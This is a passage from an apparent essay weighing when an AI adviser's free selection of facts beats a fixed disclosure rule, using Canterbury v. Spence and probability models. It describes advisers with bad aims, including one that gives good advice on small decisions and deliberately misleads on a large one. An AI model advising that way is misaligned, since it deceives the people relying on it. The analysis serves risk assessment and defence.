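Medical consent law forbids doctors from withholding a risk because they predict that disclosing it would lead the patient to refuse treatment. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals case in Washington, concerned Jerry Canterbury, who was left partly paralysed after a back operation and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon, William Spence, had not told him that the operation carried a risk of paralysis of about 1%. Spence testified that mentioning it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

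The court rejected this as a reason for silence. A doctor must disclose a risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant for the decision, and may not withhold it merely because the patient might then refuse. This applies even when the doctor is right that the patient needs the operation. The court did not suggest that the surgeon had bad motives.

This is outcome-blind selection applied to omissions. The test of significance resembles a fixed relevance rule because it depends on what a reasonable person would find significant, not on a forecast of what this patient will do. The court allowed an exception when the disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient, for instance by causing so much distress that a rational decision becomes impossible. A doctor may therefore withhold a fact because they predict it would cause a breakdown, but not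 because they predict it would lead the patient to refuse the operation. The doctor may still recommend the operation openly. An outcome-blind adviser could work the same way, selecting facts by the rule and stating any recommendation separately, so that the listener can recognise it as one.

Many American states instead set the standard by what doctors customarily disclose. A drawback of the rule is that some patients will refuse operations that would have helped them.

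### When free selection beats a blind rule

In all the AI experiments above, the designers wanted the adviser to help the user get the right answer. The experiments measure what forecasts can add when the adviser has that aim, and none of them gave the same forecasts to an adviser with a different aim.

The pump example allows a rough comparison. Suppose that an adviser with good aims, free to select any of the 15 messages, brings the manager to the right choice 90% of the time, and one with bad aims does so 10% of the time. If g is the probability that the aims are good, free selection gives the right choice with probability

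0.9g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.1 + 0.8g

A message chosen at random leads to the right choice 50% of the time, so free selection does better only if g is above 50%. If a fixed relevance rule, such as stating the two facts an engineer ranks highest, leads to the right choice 75% of the time, free selection does better only if 0.1 + 0.8g is above 0.75, which means g must be above 0.65 / 0.8, or about 81%.

More generally, let u be what good aims add to the blind rule's success rate and d what bad aims take away. Free selection is better if

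g > d / (u + d)

With the fixed rule, u is 0.15 and d is 0.65. The bar for advice is high because the rule already captures most of the benefit of good advice, while bad advice can still do a lot of damage.

The experiments suggest that u is often small. If forecasts add three points, as they did for the noisy pictures, and an ill-intentioned adviser could take away three, the bar is 50%. If the adviser could take away 15, the bar is 83%. Nobody has measured d for a real adviser and real decisions, so the bar is uncertain even where u is well known.

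The 90% and 10% are also simplifications. An adviser with good aims may be mistaken about the pump. If an adviser misjudges the right choice one time in ten, whatever its aims, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the bar against the fixed rule rises to 90%. An adviser with bad aims need not be hostile. The pump seller's adviser aims for a replacement whether or not that is the right choice. If replacement is right for half of all plants, this adviser succeeds half the time, and the bar falls to 63%.

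### Stakes, reversibility and a second adviser

Raising the stakes of every decision equally doesn't change the bar, because u and d grow in proportion. The bar rises if the mistakes a bad adviser causes are worse than ordinary ones, which seems likely, since an adviser with a harmful goal can save its efforts for the most important decisions. Suppose an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a mistake caused by a bad adviser does 10. The expected harm from free selection is then 0.1g + 9(1 − g), compared with 0.25 for the fixed rule, so the bar rises to 98%.

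Many listeners may also depend on the same adviser. If a thousand plants use the same model and it has bad aims, all thousand managers get bad advice at once. The average success rate is the same as with a thousand unrelated advisers, but the worst case is much worse, because the whole industry could run short of pumps or money at the same time.

When stakes are high, an adviser can change how people decide instead of what they hear. Under Forethought's draft standards, it can ask whether the user should make an unusually consequential decision quickly, alone or with the information at hand. An outcome-blind adviser could ask this too, provided a fixed rule about stakes triggers the question. The question is not always neutral, though. If a manager is choosing between replacing the pump and waiting, a suggestion to take more time favours waiting.

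The bar is lower for reversible decisions because the manager can learn from mistakes. Suppose the manager faces ten similar decisions, finds out after each one whether it was right, and switches permanently to the fixed rule after the first mistake. Compared with using the fixed rule throughout, a good adviser then adds about 0.98 right decisions on average and a bad one loses about 0.72, so the bar falls to 0.72 / (0.98 + 0.72), or 43%.

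Judging an adviser by its results depends on feedback that is often missing. A manager who replaces a sound pump never finds out that it would have lasted another five years, but one who keeps a failing pump finds out quickly. An adviser that favours replacement would therefore look better than it is. A capable adviser with bad aims could also give good advice on nine small decisions and deliberately give bad advice on a large one.

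A second adviser helps if the manager responds well to disagreement. Suppose that each of two advisers independently has good aims with probability g. When they disagree, their facts might simply cancel out and leave the manager at 50%. The average success rate is then

0.9g² + 0.5 · 2g(1 − g) + 0.1(1 − g)² = 0.1 + 0.8g

which is the same as with one adviser, so the bar stays at 81%. But if the manager treats disagreement as a warning and switches to the fixed rule, the middle term becomes 0.75 · 2g(1 − g), and the bar falls to 68%.

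| Situation | Required chance of good aims, against random choice | Against the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, with equally costly mistakes | 50% | 81% |
| A good adviser misjudges one case in ten | 56% | 90% |
| A bad adviser always favours replacement, which is right half the time | 0% | 63% |
| Mistakes caused by a bad adviser cost ten times as much | 96% | 98% |
| Ten decisions with feedback, dropping the adviser after one mistake | 15% | 43% |
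| Two independent advisers, with the blind rule if they disagree | 50% | 68% |

Real listeners give weight to their own first judgment instead of simply averaging the advice they hear. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and could then revise. They moved an estimated 55% of the way towards the recommendation of a personal AI or a human expert and 65% of the way towards that of a company's AI, though the estimates are imprecise. When they saw recommendations from both AIs, they still gave their own first forecast substantial weight. Relying partly on their own forecast limits the harm from a bad adviser, but it also reduces the gain from a good one.

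Adding more advisers may create a different problem, which is pressure to conform to the majority. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines advice from panels of AIs and weighs this pressure against accuracy. People can avoid the pressure by deciding before they see any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. An AI that contributes only its verdict to such a combination doesn't select facts or persuade a listener, but a biased verdict can still shift the result.

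The benefit of a second adviser also depends on whether the two are independent. If both run on the same model, or the same pump maker supplies both, they will usually both have good aims or both have bad aims. In the extreme case they never disagree, so the manager never receives a warning and the bar returns to 81%.
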